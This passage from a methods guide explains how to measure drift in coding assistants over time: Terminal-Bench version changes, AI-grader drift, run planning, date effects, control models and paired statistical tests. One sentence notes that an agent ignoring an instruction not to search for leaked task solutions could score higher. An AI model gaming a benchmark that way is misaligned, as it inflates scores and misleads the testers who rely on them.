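Terminal-Bench 3.0 replaced the old tasks with 74 new, harder ones in July 2026. Version 4.0, released in August, removed 8 tasks, fixed 19, recalibrated memory and processing power, and gave every task an eight-hour time limit. The scores below come from Terminal-Bench's notes for 3.0 and the leaderboard in *Terminal-Bench 4.0* by Snorkel AI, a data company that supports the benchmark.

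| Model | Version 2.1 | Version 3.0 | Version 4.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 83.8% | 33.8% | 44.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | 34.4% | 37.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 78.9% | 21.1% | 23.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 78.4% | 20.8% | 21.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 74.6% | 14.6% | 12.4% |

On a line chart, Fable 5 would appear to fall sharply and then partly recover, although each row follows one model under the same name. A single conversion factor would not work either, because Fable 5 gained almost 11 points between 3.0 and 4.0 while Sonnet 5 lost 2, as the last column shows. Some of these differences are noise, since the 4.0 scores have margins of 3 to 4 points, and the effort settings may also have differed.

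Dropping tasks cannot explain all of Fable 5's gain. A score of 33.8% on 74 tasks corresponds to 25 solved tasks. Even if Fable 5 had always failed the eight removed tasks, its score on the remaining 66 would have been 25/66, or 38%. The other 6 or 7 points must come from the longer limits, the repairs, noise or different settings.

The Terminal-Bench team now numbers its versions so that users know which old results remain valid. In a version number such as 4.1.2, a change to the first part means testers must rerun everything, because the tasks or the agent's working conditions have changed. If only the second part changes, they just need to regrade saved outputs, and if only the third changes, they can reuse old results.

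This rule is useful but incomplete. The team counts pinning a package whose version could change as a change of the third kind. If the package had already changed before it was pinned, old attempts may have run with different software, and reusing them would mix two environments.

Testers with scores from two versions of a benchmark can sometimes still compare them by using only the tasks that did not change. From 2.0 to 2.1, that leaves 61 of 89 tasks. From 3.0 to 4.0, it leaves few or none, because the new limits affected the whole benchmark. The same approach helps when some tasks fail to run. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI tested o3 and o4-mini on only 477 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified because of infrastructure problems. A score of 60% on those 477 tasks could be anywhere from 57% to 62% on all 500.

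Even an unchanged version can become easier if solutions to its tasks become public. Terminal-Bench 3.0 lets agents use the internet but instructs them not to search for solutions. The team removed two tasks from 4.0 because their solutions had become public. An agent that ignored the instruction could have scored higher on a later date just by finding those solutions.

### AI graders

Some benchmarks use a language model to grade qualities that fixed tests cannot measure well, such as the readability of code or the look of a website. Providers may update or retire the grading model as well as the model being tested.

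In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had old and new versions of three open models score the same machine-learning research proposals. Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5. Gemma 4 was stricter than Gemma 3 on a specially built set of examples, but not clearly stricter on ordinary proposals. Mistral-Small 3.2 gave the same score to 93% of 300 proposals, and 59% of the proposals in the top 30% changed from version 3.1. It still wrote a specific assessment of each proposal, so a tester who read only the comments might have missed the fault.

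*LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of essay grading, also found no consistent direction. Of the five updates to commercially hosted models it examined, some made the grader stricter and the others made it more lenient. Newer graders are not always more accurate, either. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) found no reliable gain in accuracy from one release of the MiniMax model to the next.

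These studies mostly did not grade code, so their results may not carry over to it. When Zhang and Yang tested the two Mistral versions on 48 code-review examples, the newer one was much more lenient but could still distinguish good from bad. A grader therefore needs to be checked on the kind of work it will grade.

Zhang and Yang propose trying a new grader on a fixed set of examples, using about 200 grading calls, before switching to it. If the new grader gives nearly everything the same score, testers should not use it. If it reorders the examples more than repeated grading by one version does, they should regrade all the old work. If it only shifts every score in the same direction, a numerical correction is enough. Zhang and Yang chose the exact thresholds after seeing some of their data, but the rule also gave a suitable diagnosis for two later pairs of models.

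The grader's instructions need to stay the same too. *Who Drifted* (2026) imitated an unannounced change in grading policy by keeping the same grading model but telling it to "reserve 4 for flawless work".

### A procedure for each date

The following steps keep most of the test fixed and reveal many of the changes that remain:

1. **Freeze the environment.** Save the finished container images, the grading tests, the harness and a local copy of every package or web page that the tasks download. Record the guaranteed memory, the shutdown limit, the time limit and the type of machine. If the grader is an open model, save its weights and instructions.

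2. **Run the reference solutions on every date.** Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0* (2026), a post by one of the benchmark's reviewers, describes a pair of automatic checks: the reference solution must score 1, and doing nothing must score 0. Repeat them a few times, including with several tasks running at once, since some faults appear only under load. If a task fails either check on one date, repair it and rerun both dates, or leave it out of both scores.

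3. **Log how every attempt ended.** Record crashes, timeouts, refusals and missing replies separately from wrong answers, and record the verdict as well. Buchanan and colleagues found that 11.8% of the timed-out attempts that reached grading still passed, because the agent had already finished the essential work. Report the score with crashes counted as failures and again without the crashed attempts. If 5.8% of attempts crash, a score of 60% becomes 63.7% when the tester leaves them out. The true pass rate probably lies between the two.

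4. **Regrade the old outputs with the current grader.** Run the first date's saved code through the tests in use on the second date. Suppose that the March outputs scored 60% in March and score 66% when regraded in April, while the new April outputs score 67%. Six of the seven points then come from the grader, and only one is left for the assistant, the working environment and noise to explain.

An audit by Buchanan and colleagues supports the second step. The cheaper AI models agreed poorly about which tasks had drifted, so the researchers relied on rerunning the reference solutions.

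A reference solution can still pass when other correct solutions fail. Ding and colleagues graded programs offline with only the packages that the reference solution needed. The reference solution passed on all 11 tasks selected for this check, but of 15 other solutions that the benchmark had previously accepted, 6 failed because they needed packages or versions that were missing. Regrading old outputs would expose this fault.

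Regrading cannot detect a change in the agent's working conditions, such as a slower network or a shorter time limit, because it reuses code the agent has already written. To check for such changes, Jarmak recommends rerunning the old version of the system on some of the old tasks. If the old version also does worse than before, a change in the test is a likely cause. If the old version of a commercial assistant is no longer available, a control model with fixed weights can take its place.

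## Planning the runs, tasks and dates

After freezing the test, a tester still has to decide how small a change to look for, which tasks to use, how many runs to do and on how many dates. The tester should decide all this before the first date, because someone who finds in April that the March runs were too few can't go back and collect more.

### The smallest change worth detecting

Jarmak advises starting from the decision that depends on the result. If a team would switch assistants only after a drop of 5 points, the test must be able to detect a 5-point drop, and paying for enough runs to detect 1 point would waste money. Writing the threshold down in advance also keeps testers from deciding afterwards that any difference they found was important.

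The same calculation can start from a fixed budget and give the minimum detectable effect, the smallest change the test will reliably detect. A tester who finds no difference can then say how large a drop the test would probably have detected. Tests that are too small also tend to exaggerate the changes they do find, because only unusually large estimates pass the significance threshold.

### Choosing the tasks

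The tasks should leave room for scores to rise and fall. Scores can only fall on a task that the assistant always solves, and can only rise on one that it never solves. In a pilot for *DeltaSelect*, a method for cheap comparisons of coding agents, a model at high effort passed at least 96.7% of the relevant checks on five of six tasks and none on the sixth, which left almost no way to measure an improvement. Some tasks that the assistant always solves are still worth keeping to detect a decline, because they add no noise and even a few new failures among them are informative.

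The task set also has to stay the same for the whole study, and public indexes change too quickly for that. Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Index Methodology* describes an index that gives each agent three attempts at each of 322 tasks. The index went through eight versions between May and November 2026 and replaced its code-writing benchmark three times. The current code-writing tasks are not public, so outsiders can't save a copy of them to use in later tests.

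Results on tasks from the same project may also be correlated, so a score from 500 tasks in a few projects can be less precise than one from 500 tasks in many. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) gives a correction for this. If each source (here, a project) supplies V tasks and ρ is the correlation between results from the same source, the usual margin of error grows by a factor of √(1 + (V − 1)ρ). With ten tasks per project and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is √1.9, which makes the margin 38% wider. Estimating ρ takes a pilot with several tasks from each of at least 15 sources. In the paper's mathematics example, the pilot cost more than the evaluation itself, so a pilot is worthwhile only when the tester will reuse the estimate, as in a series of retests.

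### How many runs

Suppose that the standard deviation between identical runs is σ and the tester wants to detect a change of Δ. Bjarnason and colleagues give the number of runs needed on each side of the comparison:

n = 2 × ( (z₁ + z₂) × σ / Δ )²

The value z₁ sets the false-alarm rate and is 1.96 for the usual 5%. The value z₂ sets the power, the chance of detecting a real change of size Δ, and is 0.84 for 80% power. With these values, the formula becomes n = 15.7 × (σ/Δ)². For σ = 1.5 points and Δ = 2 points, it gives 8.8, which rounds up to 9 runs per side.

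| Change to detect | σ = 0.7 points | σ = 1.5 points | σ = 1.8 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 8 runs per side | 36 | 51 |
| 2 points | 2 | 9 | 13 |
| 5 points | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The three columns are the lowest, median and highest standard deviations that Bjarnason and colleagues measured on SWE-bench Verified. Detecting a change half as large takes four times as many runs. Raising the power from 80% to 95% increases the nine runs to 15.

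The formula treats σ as known. A tester who has to estimate it from the same runs needs about one more run per side, and the smallest entries in the table are much too low. With two runs per side and a true σ of 1.5, an ordinary t-test would detect a 5-point change less than half the time. A pilot can give a better estimate of σ. Jarmak repeats a recommendation from reinforcement learning to do at least 20 pilot runs. Few testers can do that many with a coding agent, but the prediction from individual tasks, described earlier, needs only two or three.

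### More tasks or more runs?

Whether to add tasks or repeat runs depends on what the tester wants to know. If the question is just whether the assistant changed on this set of tasks, only the total number of attempts matters. Ten runs of 50 tasks have the same sampling noise as one run of 500 similar tasks.

If the question is whether the assistant changed at programming in general, the choice of tasks adds an error of its own. With N tasks and m runs of each on both sides,

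variance of the average change = (1/N) × (V + 2W/m)

where V is the variance of the true change from task to task, and W is the average of p_i(1 − p_i), the noise of a single attempt. More runs shrink only the second term. Suppose an update completely breaks one task in ten and leaves the others alone, so that the true drop is 10 points. V is then 0.1 × 0.9, or 0.09. A sample of 50 tasks might happen to contain two of the broken tasks or eight, so the measured drop would typically be off by 4.2 points however often the tester repeated it. With 500 tasks, the typical error would be 1.3 points.

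Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured how far repeated runs can narrow the margin of error for a single score. They ran 16 models five times each on 99 recent LeetCode problems. On average, a model got the same result all five times on 80% of the problems, so repetition had little variation to remove. Even unlimited runs would have narrowed the margin of error by only 14% for the typical model and 23% for the noisiest.

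Those models wrote one short program at a low temperature, and repeated runs can narrow the margin more for agents. The figures from Bjarnason and colleagues for DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym (a pass rate of 34.4% and a standard deviation of 1.5 points) imply that unlimited runs would narrow it by about 29%. The same calculation gives 14% for the steadier Devstral-2 in the other harness.

Cost matters too, because someone has to write and check each new task. Zhou and colleagues calculate that on their benchmark, repeating tasks becomes worthwhile once a new task costs about as much as 3.5 attempts, and five runs per task are ideal when it costs about as much as 88 attempts. Missing the ideal number does little harm. If a new task cost only a tenth as much as that, five runs would still give a margin of error only 9% wider than the best design.

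A tester using an existing benchmark should run every valid task once before repeating any. After that, adding new tasks usually costs far more than repeating existing ones, so the money is better spent on repeats. The tester needs two or three runs anyway to measure the noise.

### Why one date is not enough

The nine runs per side assume that nothing shifts a whole day's runs together. A date effect does exactly that. Let τ be the standard deviation of these daily shifts, and suppose that the tester compares two periods, such as the first halves of March and April, with d dates in each and m runs on each date. The difference between the two averages then has

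variance = 2 × ( τ²/d + σ²/(d × m) ).

Extra runs on the same date shrink only the second term, while extra dates shrink both. The smallest change that the test detects with 80% power is 2.8 times the square root of this variance. For σ = 1.5, the same nine runs per period give very different results depending on how the tester spreads them:

| Runs in each period | τ = 0 | τ = 0.5 | τ = 1.0 | τ = 2.0 |
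|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine on one date | 2.0 points | 2.8 | 4.4 | 8.2 |
| Three on each of three dates | 2.0 | 2.3 | 3.0 | 5.0 |
| One on each of nine dates | 2.0 | 2.1 | 2.4 | 3.3 |

With τ = 1.0, a tester who used only one date per period could not reliably detect a change smaller than about 4.0 points, even with unlimited runs. If nothing lasting had changed, a tester who did nine runs on one day in March and nine on one day in April, and allowed only for run-to-run noise, would still report a significant change 38% of the time.

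To detect 2 points with τ = 1.0, the tester needs 13 dates per period with one run each, or 7 dates with three runs each. The second plan takes fewer days but 21 runs per period instead of 13. If preparing a date adds a cost, such as an hour of labor to check the containers, the cheapest number of runs per date is (σ/τ) × √(cost of preparing a date / cost of a run). When preparing a date costs as much as four runs, the formula gives three runs per date.

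The formula assumes that the shifts on different dates are independent. A fault that lasts a week affects every date in that week, so nine consecutive days may be much less informative than nine dates spread over a month. But the provider may change the product during a long period, and the average would then mix two versions. Two weeks per period is a reasonable compromise for a monthly retest. The tester should check the provider's announcements before averaging the dates.

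### How large are date effects?

The value of 1.0 in the example is an assumption. The studies that come closest to measuring τ did not use programming tasks, and they leave its size uncertain.

Tschisgale and Wulff (2026), in *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, sent one physics question to a fixed snapshot of GPT-4o ten times every three hours from August 5 to October 31, 2025. They found no lasting trend, but they attributed 20.3% of the variance in the ten-answer averages to daily and weekly cycles, which together could move the score by 0.139 on a scale from 0 to 1. They suggest that providers may save computing power when their servers are busy, though they had no way to check.

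Their own figures suggest a smaller effect. Single answers had a standard deviation of 0.260, so averages of ten would have a standard deviation of 0.260/√10, or 0.082, even if the time of day made no difference. Dividing the strength of the six reported cycles by their 20.3% share implies that the actual standard deviation of the averages was about 0.083. The time effect could therefore be anywhere from zero to about 3 points out of 100. Some of the cycles may also be due to chance. The analysis tested almost 90 frequencies, each against a threshold that pure noise would exceed 5% of the time, so about four should have exceeded it by chance.

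An effect on one question also does not necessarily shift a benchmark score by the same amount. If busy servers lower results on only some tasks, the shifts partly average out over 500 tasks. If they lower results on all tasks equally, for example through timeouts, the benchmark score shifts by the full amount.

*GardenBench* (Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia and colleagues, 2026) put about 100 short everyday questions to 16 models, most of them once a day at 2 a.m. Over two weeks in August 2026, scores moved daily and models swapped places in the ranking. *GardenBench* concludes that models may improve and degrade after release. But ordinary sampling noise would produce the same changes, and one run per date isn't enough to tell noise from real change.

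A second run on each date solves this. The variance of the daily averages is τ² + σ²/m, so subtracting the known noise leaves an estimate of τ:

τ² ≈ variance of the daily averages − s²/m

where s is the standard deviation of runs within a date. Suppose a tester does two runs on each of ten dates, and both s and the standard deviation of the daily averages are 1.5 points. Then τ² is about 2.25 − 1.125, which makes τ about 1.1 points. Ten dates give only a rough figure, and a negative result means that the date effect was too small to measure. Until testers have such a figure for their own setup, they do better to spread their runs over dates. If τ turns out to be zero, spreading has cost them no precision.

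### What a control model can reveal

A control model with fixed weights, tested on every date, can reveal changes in the test itself. Depending on where it runs, it may also reveal other changes.

A control on the tester's own hardware can't reveal anything about the provider's servers, because it doesn't use them. Tschisgale and Wulff suggest turning this to advantage: a daily cycle caused by busy servers should disappear in a locally run model. A second control can cover the provider's side. It should be an older snapshot from the same provider, reached through the same API, whose weights the provider promises not to change. Together the two narrow down the cause:

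| Assistant | Local control | Older snapshot from the same provider | Most likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls | Steady | Steady | The assistant's model, harness or settings |
| Falls | Steady | Falls | The provider's servers, or the connection to them |
| Falls | Falls | Falls | The test |
| Steady | Falls | Falls | A harder test, hiding an improvement in the assistant |

None of these interpretations is certain. A fault can affect only some models or some servers, as Anthropic's did in 2025. A stricter time limit may lower a slow assistant's score without affecting a fast control's. You also can't use a control to tell new weights from a lower default effort setting, since it shares neither with the assistant.

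A good control should run in the same harness as the assistant where possible, take about as long per task, and solve a similar share of the tasks. A weak control would have shown little of the effect of the Terminal-Bench repairs, which mainly helped strong systems. Even a control with stable scores can be a poor choice if it solves few tasks, because its score has little room to fall. Qwen3-32B had the smallest spread that Bjarnason and colleagues measured, 0.7 points, but it solved only 16.4% of the tasks.

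The tester also has to be able to run the control until the study ends, which means saving its weights, serving software, number format and settings, and using the same type of GPU each time. This need not be prohibitively expensive. Bjarnason and colleagues used about 3,500 GPU-hours for 80 full runs of two 32-billion-parameter models, or about 44 GPU-hours per run of 500 tasks.

Subtracting the control's change from the assistant's change removes shifts that affect both models equally, but it adds the control's own noise. With nine runs each, σ = 1.5 for both and no date effect, the smallest detectable change grows from 2.0 to 2.8 points. Subtraction helps only if the day-to-day shifts shared by both models are larger than the noise in the control's daily average. With one control run per date, the shared shifts would need a standard deviation above 1.5 points. In most studies, the control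 is more useful for showing the tester when to inspect the test.

### The order of the runs

If the assistant always runs in the morning and the control always runs at night, a difference between them may come from the time of day. Interleaving the runs prevents this. On one date the order could be assistant, control, control, assistant, and on the next date the reverse. Each system then gets the same share of early and late slots, and a steady slowdown over the day affects both equally.

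The starting hour should also vary from date to date, with the same mix of hours and weekdays in both periods. Otherwise a tester who worked at weekends in March and on weekdays in April would mistake a weekly cycle for drift. Tschisgale and Wulff recommend spacing runs evenly over one or more full weeks. Testers cannot plan run times this way with cheap batch services, which accept thousands of requests at once and return the answers later. Zhou and colleagues used such services and could not check for changes over time, because the providers did not reveal when they had processed each request.

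Jarmak recommends shuffling the order of tasks and other incidental choices, then giving both systems the same shuffled versions. Randomising many of these choices and averaging the results works about as well as controlling each one separately, and takes a small fraction of the computing. The tester must decide which runs to pair before seeing any results. Both systems also have to receive exactly the same task, and tasks with the same name can differ. In one of Jarmak's own designs, one system got the original code repository and the other got a transformed copy, so Jarmak rejected the pairing.

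The way testers access the model also has to stay the same. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) compared the API and the chat website for seven systems on nine benchmarks, none of which tested coding. API scores were 3.4 points higher on average. A tester who used the website on one date and the API on the other could mistake that gap for drift.

If the provider still offers both the old and new snapshots, the best way to test whether the new one is worse is to interleave runs of both on the same dates. Date effects that change both snapshots' scores equally then cancel out. This design can't be used to retest a single product that changes over time, because the earlier version is no longer available by the time of the retest.

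### Cheaper designs

Thirteen runs of 500 tasks in each of two periods come to 13,000 attempts, which is more than many testers can pay for.

DeltaSelect cuts the number of tasks. It starts from published results for a benchmark called DeepSWE (unrelated to the model DeepSWE-preview), in which 50 combinations of model and effort level tried 113 tasks, four times each. The method then works as follows:

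1. For each task, draw one of the four attempts at random for every combination, and calculate how closely these single results track the full benchmark scores. Repeat this 10,000 times and rank the tasks by a cautious figure, the correlation that 95% of the draws exceed. Only 22 of the 113 tasks reached 0.50.
2. Score each attempt by the share of the new tests it passes, which keeps the partial progress that a pass or fail discards.
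3. Convert each task's result to the scale of the full benchmark, and give more weight to tasks that predict the full score well.
4. Go down the ranking and take every task that still fits the budget, then freeze the set.

In one example, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 20.3 points apart on the full benchmark, which took 898 attempts and cost $3,064. DeltaSelect would need nine tasks, with one attempt per task for each model, to show that the two differ, at a cost of $113. This 27-fold saving is projected from old results rather than measured in a new experiment. It comes from a combination of fewer tasks, partial credit and fewer attempts, and no one has checked whether nine randomly chosen tasks would do as well.

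Small changes in score still cannot be detected reliably. In a case study, the developer used eight selected tasks to revise the instructions for an agent built on Codex. The cost fell by 58%, with a saving on every task (p = 0.008), while the score rose by 5.9 points, well within noise (p = 0.33). The standard error of the score difference was also 5.9 points, so such a test could reliably detect only changes of about 17 points or more.

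Testers need their own baseline, because published scores can change with the harness. One model scored −0.5% on the converted scale in the original harness (the conversion can produce values below zero) and 20.4% in Codex. The tasks were also chosen because they separated past models, so a new fault may show up in tasks that were left out. DeltaSelect suits a developer who changes a prompt every day and wants to catch large effects, but a tester looking for a 2-point drift between March and April needs the larger design.

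Another way to save attempts is to keep all the tasks but give more attempts to the uncertain ones. *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (2026) uses a small pilot to find the uncertain tasks. In theory, each task should receive attempts in proportion to √(p_i(1 − p_i)). In the earlier example of 500 tasks, 200 are coin tosses and 300 are certain. Three full runs use 1,500 attempts and leave a standard deviation of 0.82 points. Giving each certain task one attempt and each coin toss six also uses 1,500 attempts, but lowers the standard deviation to 0.58 points, the same as six full runs.

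A real pilot would identify the coin-toss tasks less accurately, so the saving would be smaller. The final average still has to count every task equally, or the extra attempts would bias it. The tasks that look certain also need at least one attempt on every date, because an assistant that has become worse may start failing them.

*Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) used fewer repeat runs instead. It ran each unmodified agent three times, measured its noise, and assumed that modified versions tested only once were equally noisy. It checked this on nine modified versions that it had run repeatedly, and the assumption held for eight. A retest could likewise use a noise estimate from the first period. With σ = 1.5, three runs in March and one in April would detect a change of about 4.9 points if there were no date effect. But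 three run scores alone are not enough for the noise estimate, which has to come from a larger pilot or from the results on individual tasks.

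## Testing whether two dates really differ

Suppose a tester ran the same 200 tasks five times in March and five times in April. The product solved an average of 62% in March and 58% in April, while a control model with fixed weights went from 45% to 42.5% on the same tasks. In this invented example, the same attempts can suggest no clear change, a real decline, or a decline that the control may share, depending on the analysis.

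### Comparing task by task

The obvious analysis counts 620 passes in 1,000 attempts in March and 580 in 1,000 in April. If all the attempts were independent, the standard error of the difference (its typical chance deviation) would be

√(0.62 × 0.38/1000 + 0.58 × 0.42/1000) = 2.19 percentage points.

A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate. Here it runs from −8.3 to +0.3 points. Because the interval includes zero, the tester would report no clear change.

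But the attempts are not independent. Five attempts at one task share that task's difficulty, and the April tasks were the same as the March tasks. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends comparing the two sides task by task instead. Let d_i be the share of April attempts at task i that passed, minus the share in March, and let d be the average of these differences over all N tasks. The average is still −4 points, but its standard error is now

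paired standard error = √( [ (d_1 − d)² + … + (d_N − d)² ] / (N × (N − 1)) ).

If an assistant fails a task on both dates, the difference between its two scores on that task is zero, so the task's difficulty doesn't add to the uncertainty in the comparison.

In the example, the average variance within a task, W, is 0.10. As described earlier, pass@1 − pass^2 estimates it for each date. If every task became harder by the same amount, only this noise would make the differences vary, and with m runs per date the paired standard error would be about

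√( 2W / (m × N) ) = √( 0.20 / 1000 ) = 1.41 points.

The interval is then −6.8 to −1.2, so the tester can say that the score on these tasks fell by more than the variation between runs explains. This interval doesn't account for differences between days. If all five runs in each month took place on a single day, and scores typically differ by 1 point between days, the interval widens to −7.9 to −0.1.

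The p-value is about 0.005, so a gap this large would arise about once in 200 retests if nothing had changed. The p-value doesn't measure the size of the drop, which could be anywhere from barely 1 point to almost 7. Even a difference that is certain can matter little to someone who uses the product once. When Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka switched their agents to a larger model, the average improvement was 7.1 standard errors from zero, but the smaller model still did better 28% of the time when a single run of each was compared.

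Pairing helps most when the tester also averages several runs. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calculates the effect for HumanEval, which has 164 problems. Two typical models must differ by about 11 points to reach significance in an unpaired comparison with one answer per problem. Either pairing or averaging lowers this threshold to 8 points, and using both lowers it to between 2 and 4.

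Wang also compared two models trained from the same starting point on SWE-bench Verified. This comparison is closer to a retest because the models mostly solve the same tasks. The unpaired analysis did not detect a difference between them. In the paired analysis, the difference was 1.7 standard errors with one answer per task and 3.5 after averaging over five successive stages of training.

The subtraction works only if each task was the same on both dates. Jarmak points out that the tool permissions and scoring must match, as well as the code.

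### These tasks or programming in general

The 1.41-point standard error applies to a change on these 200 tasks, not to a change on similar tasks in general. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US standards institute NIST, calls accuracy on a fixed set of tasks benchmark accuracy and accuracy on similar tasks in general generalized accuracy. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, according to NIST's summary of the work, *New Report*.

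For the second target, the standard error must also include V, the planning formula's term for the variance of the true change across tasks. If the true changes have a standard deviation of 20 points, the interval is −7.9 to −0.1. If the standard deviation is 25 points, the interval is −8.4 to +0.4, which includes zero, so the tester can no longer be confident of a general decline.

Miller's formula includes V automatically because it uses the observed differences. Comparing its standard error with the one based on W alone is still useful. If Miller's is much larger, the change was uneven across tasks, and the tester should look for a group that broke.

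Pooling all the attempts gives an interval of the wrong width for both questions. On the LeetCode problems that Zhou and colleagues used, the pooled interval for a single score was about half the correct width for new problems and twice the correct width for the fixed set. In their simulations, a pooled "95%" interval contained the true average for similar problems only 60% to 72% of the time.

The task-clustered bootstrap gives an interval for similar tasks without a formula for the standard error. It imitates the drawing of a new task set by resampling the old one:

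1. Draw 200 tasks at random from the 200, with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. For every drawn task, take its difference d_i, with all its attempts from both dates.
3. Average the 200 differences.
4. Repeat this at least 2,000 times. The interval runs from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile of the averages.

In symbols, if i_1 to i_N are the tasks drawn in repetition b, then

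D_b = (1/N) × ( d_{i_1} + … + d_{i_N} ),

and the interval comes from the percentiles of D_1, D_2 and so on.

Zhou and colleagues add a step between the second and third in which they also resample the attempts within each task. This counts some of the noise twice. On their benchmark the effect was small, at most 4.8% of the interval's width, because the problems differed far more in difficulty than the attempts at one problem did. But in a retest, pairing removes the differences in difficulty, and most of the remaining variation is noise between attempts. If all tasks changed equally in the worked example, the extra step would make the interval about a third too wide, so leaving it out is better.

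When several tasks come from the same software project, the bootstrap should draw whole projects instead of individual tasks. Miller's equivalent formula for the standard error adds up d_i − d within each project, squares each total, adds the squares, takes the square root and divides by N. On a reading benchmark with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the standard error of a single score tripled when Miller allowed for questions that shared a passage.

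### One run on each date

With one run per date, each task has four possible outcomes, and McNemar's test uses the two in which the result changed. Let b be the number of tasks that passed in March and failed in April, and c the number that failed in March and passed in April. If no task's chance of passing changed, each of these tasks was equally likely to switch in either direction, so the test is the coin-toss calculation used earlier for Copilot, with b + c tosses.

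The invented product might pass 124 tasks in a single March run and 116 in a single April run. With W at 0.10, about 40 tasks would switch results by chance, for instance 24 from pass to fail (b) and 16 from fail to pass (c). Forty coin tosses give a split at least that uneven 27% of the time.

An interval can come from the same two counts. *Disentangling Linguistic Relatedness from Task Alignment in Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2026), which compares models before and after extra training on the same questions, uses

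change = (c − b)/N

standard error = √( b + c − (c − b)²/N ) / N.

For the example, this gives a difference of −4 points, with a standard error of 3.15 and an interval from −10.2 to +2.2. The drop is the same size as before, but a single run per date is not enough to show that it is real.

Readers of a published comparison often have only the two scores. Wang found that, for similar models, the paired standard error is usually close to the standard error of one score, √(p(1 − p)/N), which would be 3.4 points here.

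### Corrections for small task sets

The factor of 1.96 assumes a large number of tasks, but Jarmak's rerun of two agent configurations, described in the first section, had only five. Jarmak averaged the three repeats into one score per task and configuration, which left five differences. Their average was 2.41 standard errors from zero. The t-distribution gives a threshold of 2.78 for five differences, so the interval included zero, although the result would have looked significant with a threshold of 1.96.

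Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested Miller's approach on simulated benchmarks with 3 to 100 questions and found that both its intervals and bootstrap intervals were too narrow. Even with 100 questions, the ordinary 95% interval for a single score contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. They recommend Bayesian intervals, which start from a range of plausible scores and update it with the results.

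Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, compared more methods on sets of 15 to 100 items. For pass or fail results on the same tasks, an interval by the statisticians Bonett and Price was more dependable than the Bayesian one and faster to compute. It adds 1 to both b and c, and 2 to N, before applying nearly the same formula:

change = (c − b)/(N + 2)

standard error = √( [ (b + c + 2)/(N + 2) − change² ] / (N + 2) ).

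The correction hardly matters with 200 tasks, where the interval in the example becomes −10.2 to +2.3, but it can matter a lot with 20. If two runs agree on all 20 tasks, the uncorrected formula gives a change of zero with no uncertainty, while the corrected interval extends 12.6 points on either side of zero.

Arawjo recommends calculating the p-value with the mid-p version of McNemar's test, which counts only half the probability of the observed split. This lowers the p-value in the example from 0.27 to 0.21. Arawjo's software reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items.

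Arawjo advises against bootstrap intervals below 100 items, while Zhou and colleagues found that bootstrap intervals worked well on simulated sets of 99 problems. These findings are compatible because Zhou and colleagues averaged five runs and looked at single scores, while Arawjo's results cover only one run per item. For a few dozen tasks with several runs each, testing the differences d_i against a threshold from the t-distribution is a reasonable choice, though a cautious tester would treat a borderline result as unresolved.

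### Subtracting the control's change

The control model fell by 2.5 points, so the test may have become harder. To adjust for this, the tester subtracts the control's change from the product's change on each task, then averages the results. If the control is as noisy as the product, four noisy averages now enter each task's result instead of two:

adjusted change = −4.0 − (−2.5) = −1.5 points

standard error = √( 4W / (m × N) ) = 2.0 points.

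| Analysis | Change | 95% interval | What the tester may conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product, all attempts pooled | −4.0 | −8.3 to +0.3 | Nothing, because the interval fits neither question |
| Product, task by task | −4.0 | −6.8 to −1.2 | The score on these tasks fell, for whatever reason |
| Control, task by task | −2.5 | −5.3 to +0.3 | The test may have become harder, or this may be noise |
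| Product minus control | −1.5 | −5.4 to +2.4 | The product may or may not have fallen more than the control |

Whether the product itself got worse depends on the difference between its change and the control's, and the last row shows that this difference could easily be zero. It is a common mistake to conclude that the product got worse because the second and third rows show a significant fall for the product but not for the control.

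The adjusted result doesn't rule out a real decline in the product either, since the data are also consistent with a drop 5 points larger than the control's. If the estimate stayed at −1.5 points, excluding zero would take about 35 runs of each system on each date.

Subtraction also works only if a harder test lowers both systems' scores by the same number of points. The Terminal-Bench repairs didn't affect scores equally, raising those of strong systems more than those of weak ones. The tester should therefore report both the adjusted and the unadjusted change, and decide before the first test date which one to use to judge whether the system changed. Otherwise the tester can too easily favor whichever one gives the expected answer.

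### When there are many comparisons

A tester who splits the results by programming language, difficulty and type of bug may end up with 20 comparisons. If nothing has changed and the comparisons are independent, the chance that at least one reaches p < 0.05 is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%.

Holm's procedure keeps that chance at 5%. The tester sorts the k p-values, compares the smallest with 0.05/k, the next with 0.05/(k − 1), and so on, and stops at the first one above its threshold. The product's paired result in the worked example (p = 0.0047) would still be significant if it were the smallest of ten p-values, where the threshold is 0.005, but not if it were the smallest of eleven. For comparing many models on shared items, Arawjo recommends less strict procedures and wider intervals for all the differences.

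Checking every task individually for breakage is an extreme case of multiple testing. With five runs per date, the strongest possible evidence that a task broke is five passes in March and five failures in April. Fisher's exact test, the standard test for two small groups, gives that result a p-value of 0.008, but Holm's correction for 200 tasks requires the smallest p-value to be at most 0.00025. A task would need at least eight runs per date before it could meet that threshold. A list of tasks that seem to have broken is still useful for deciding which logs to read first.

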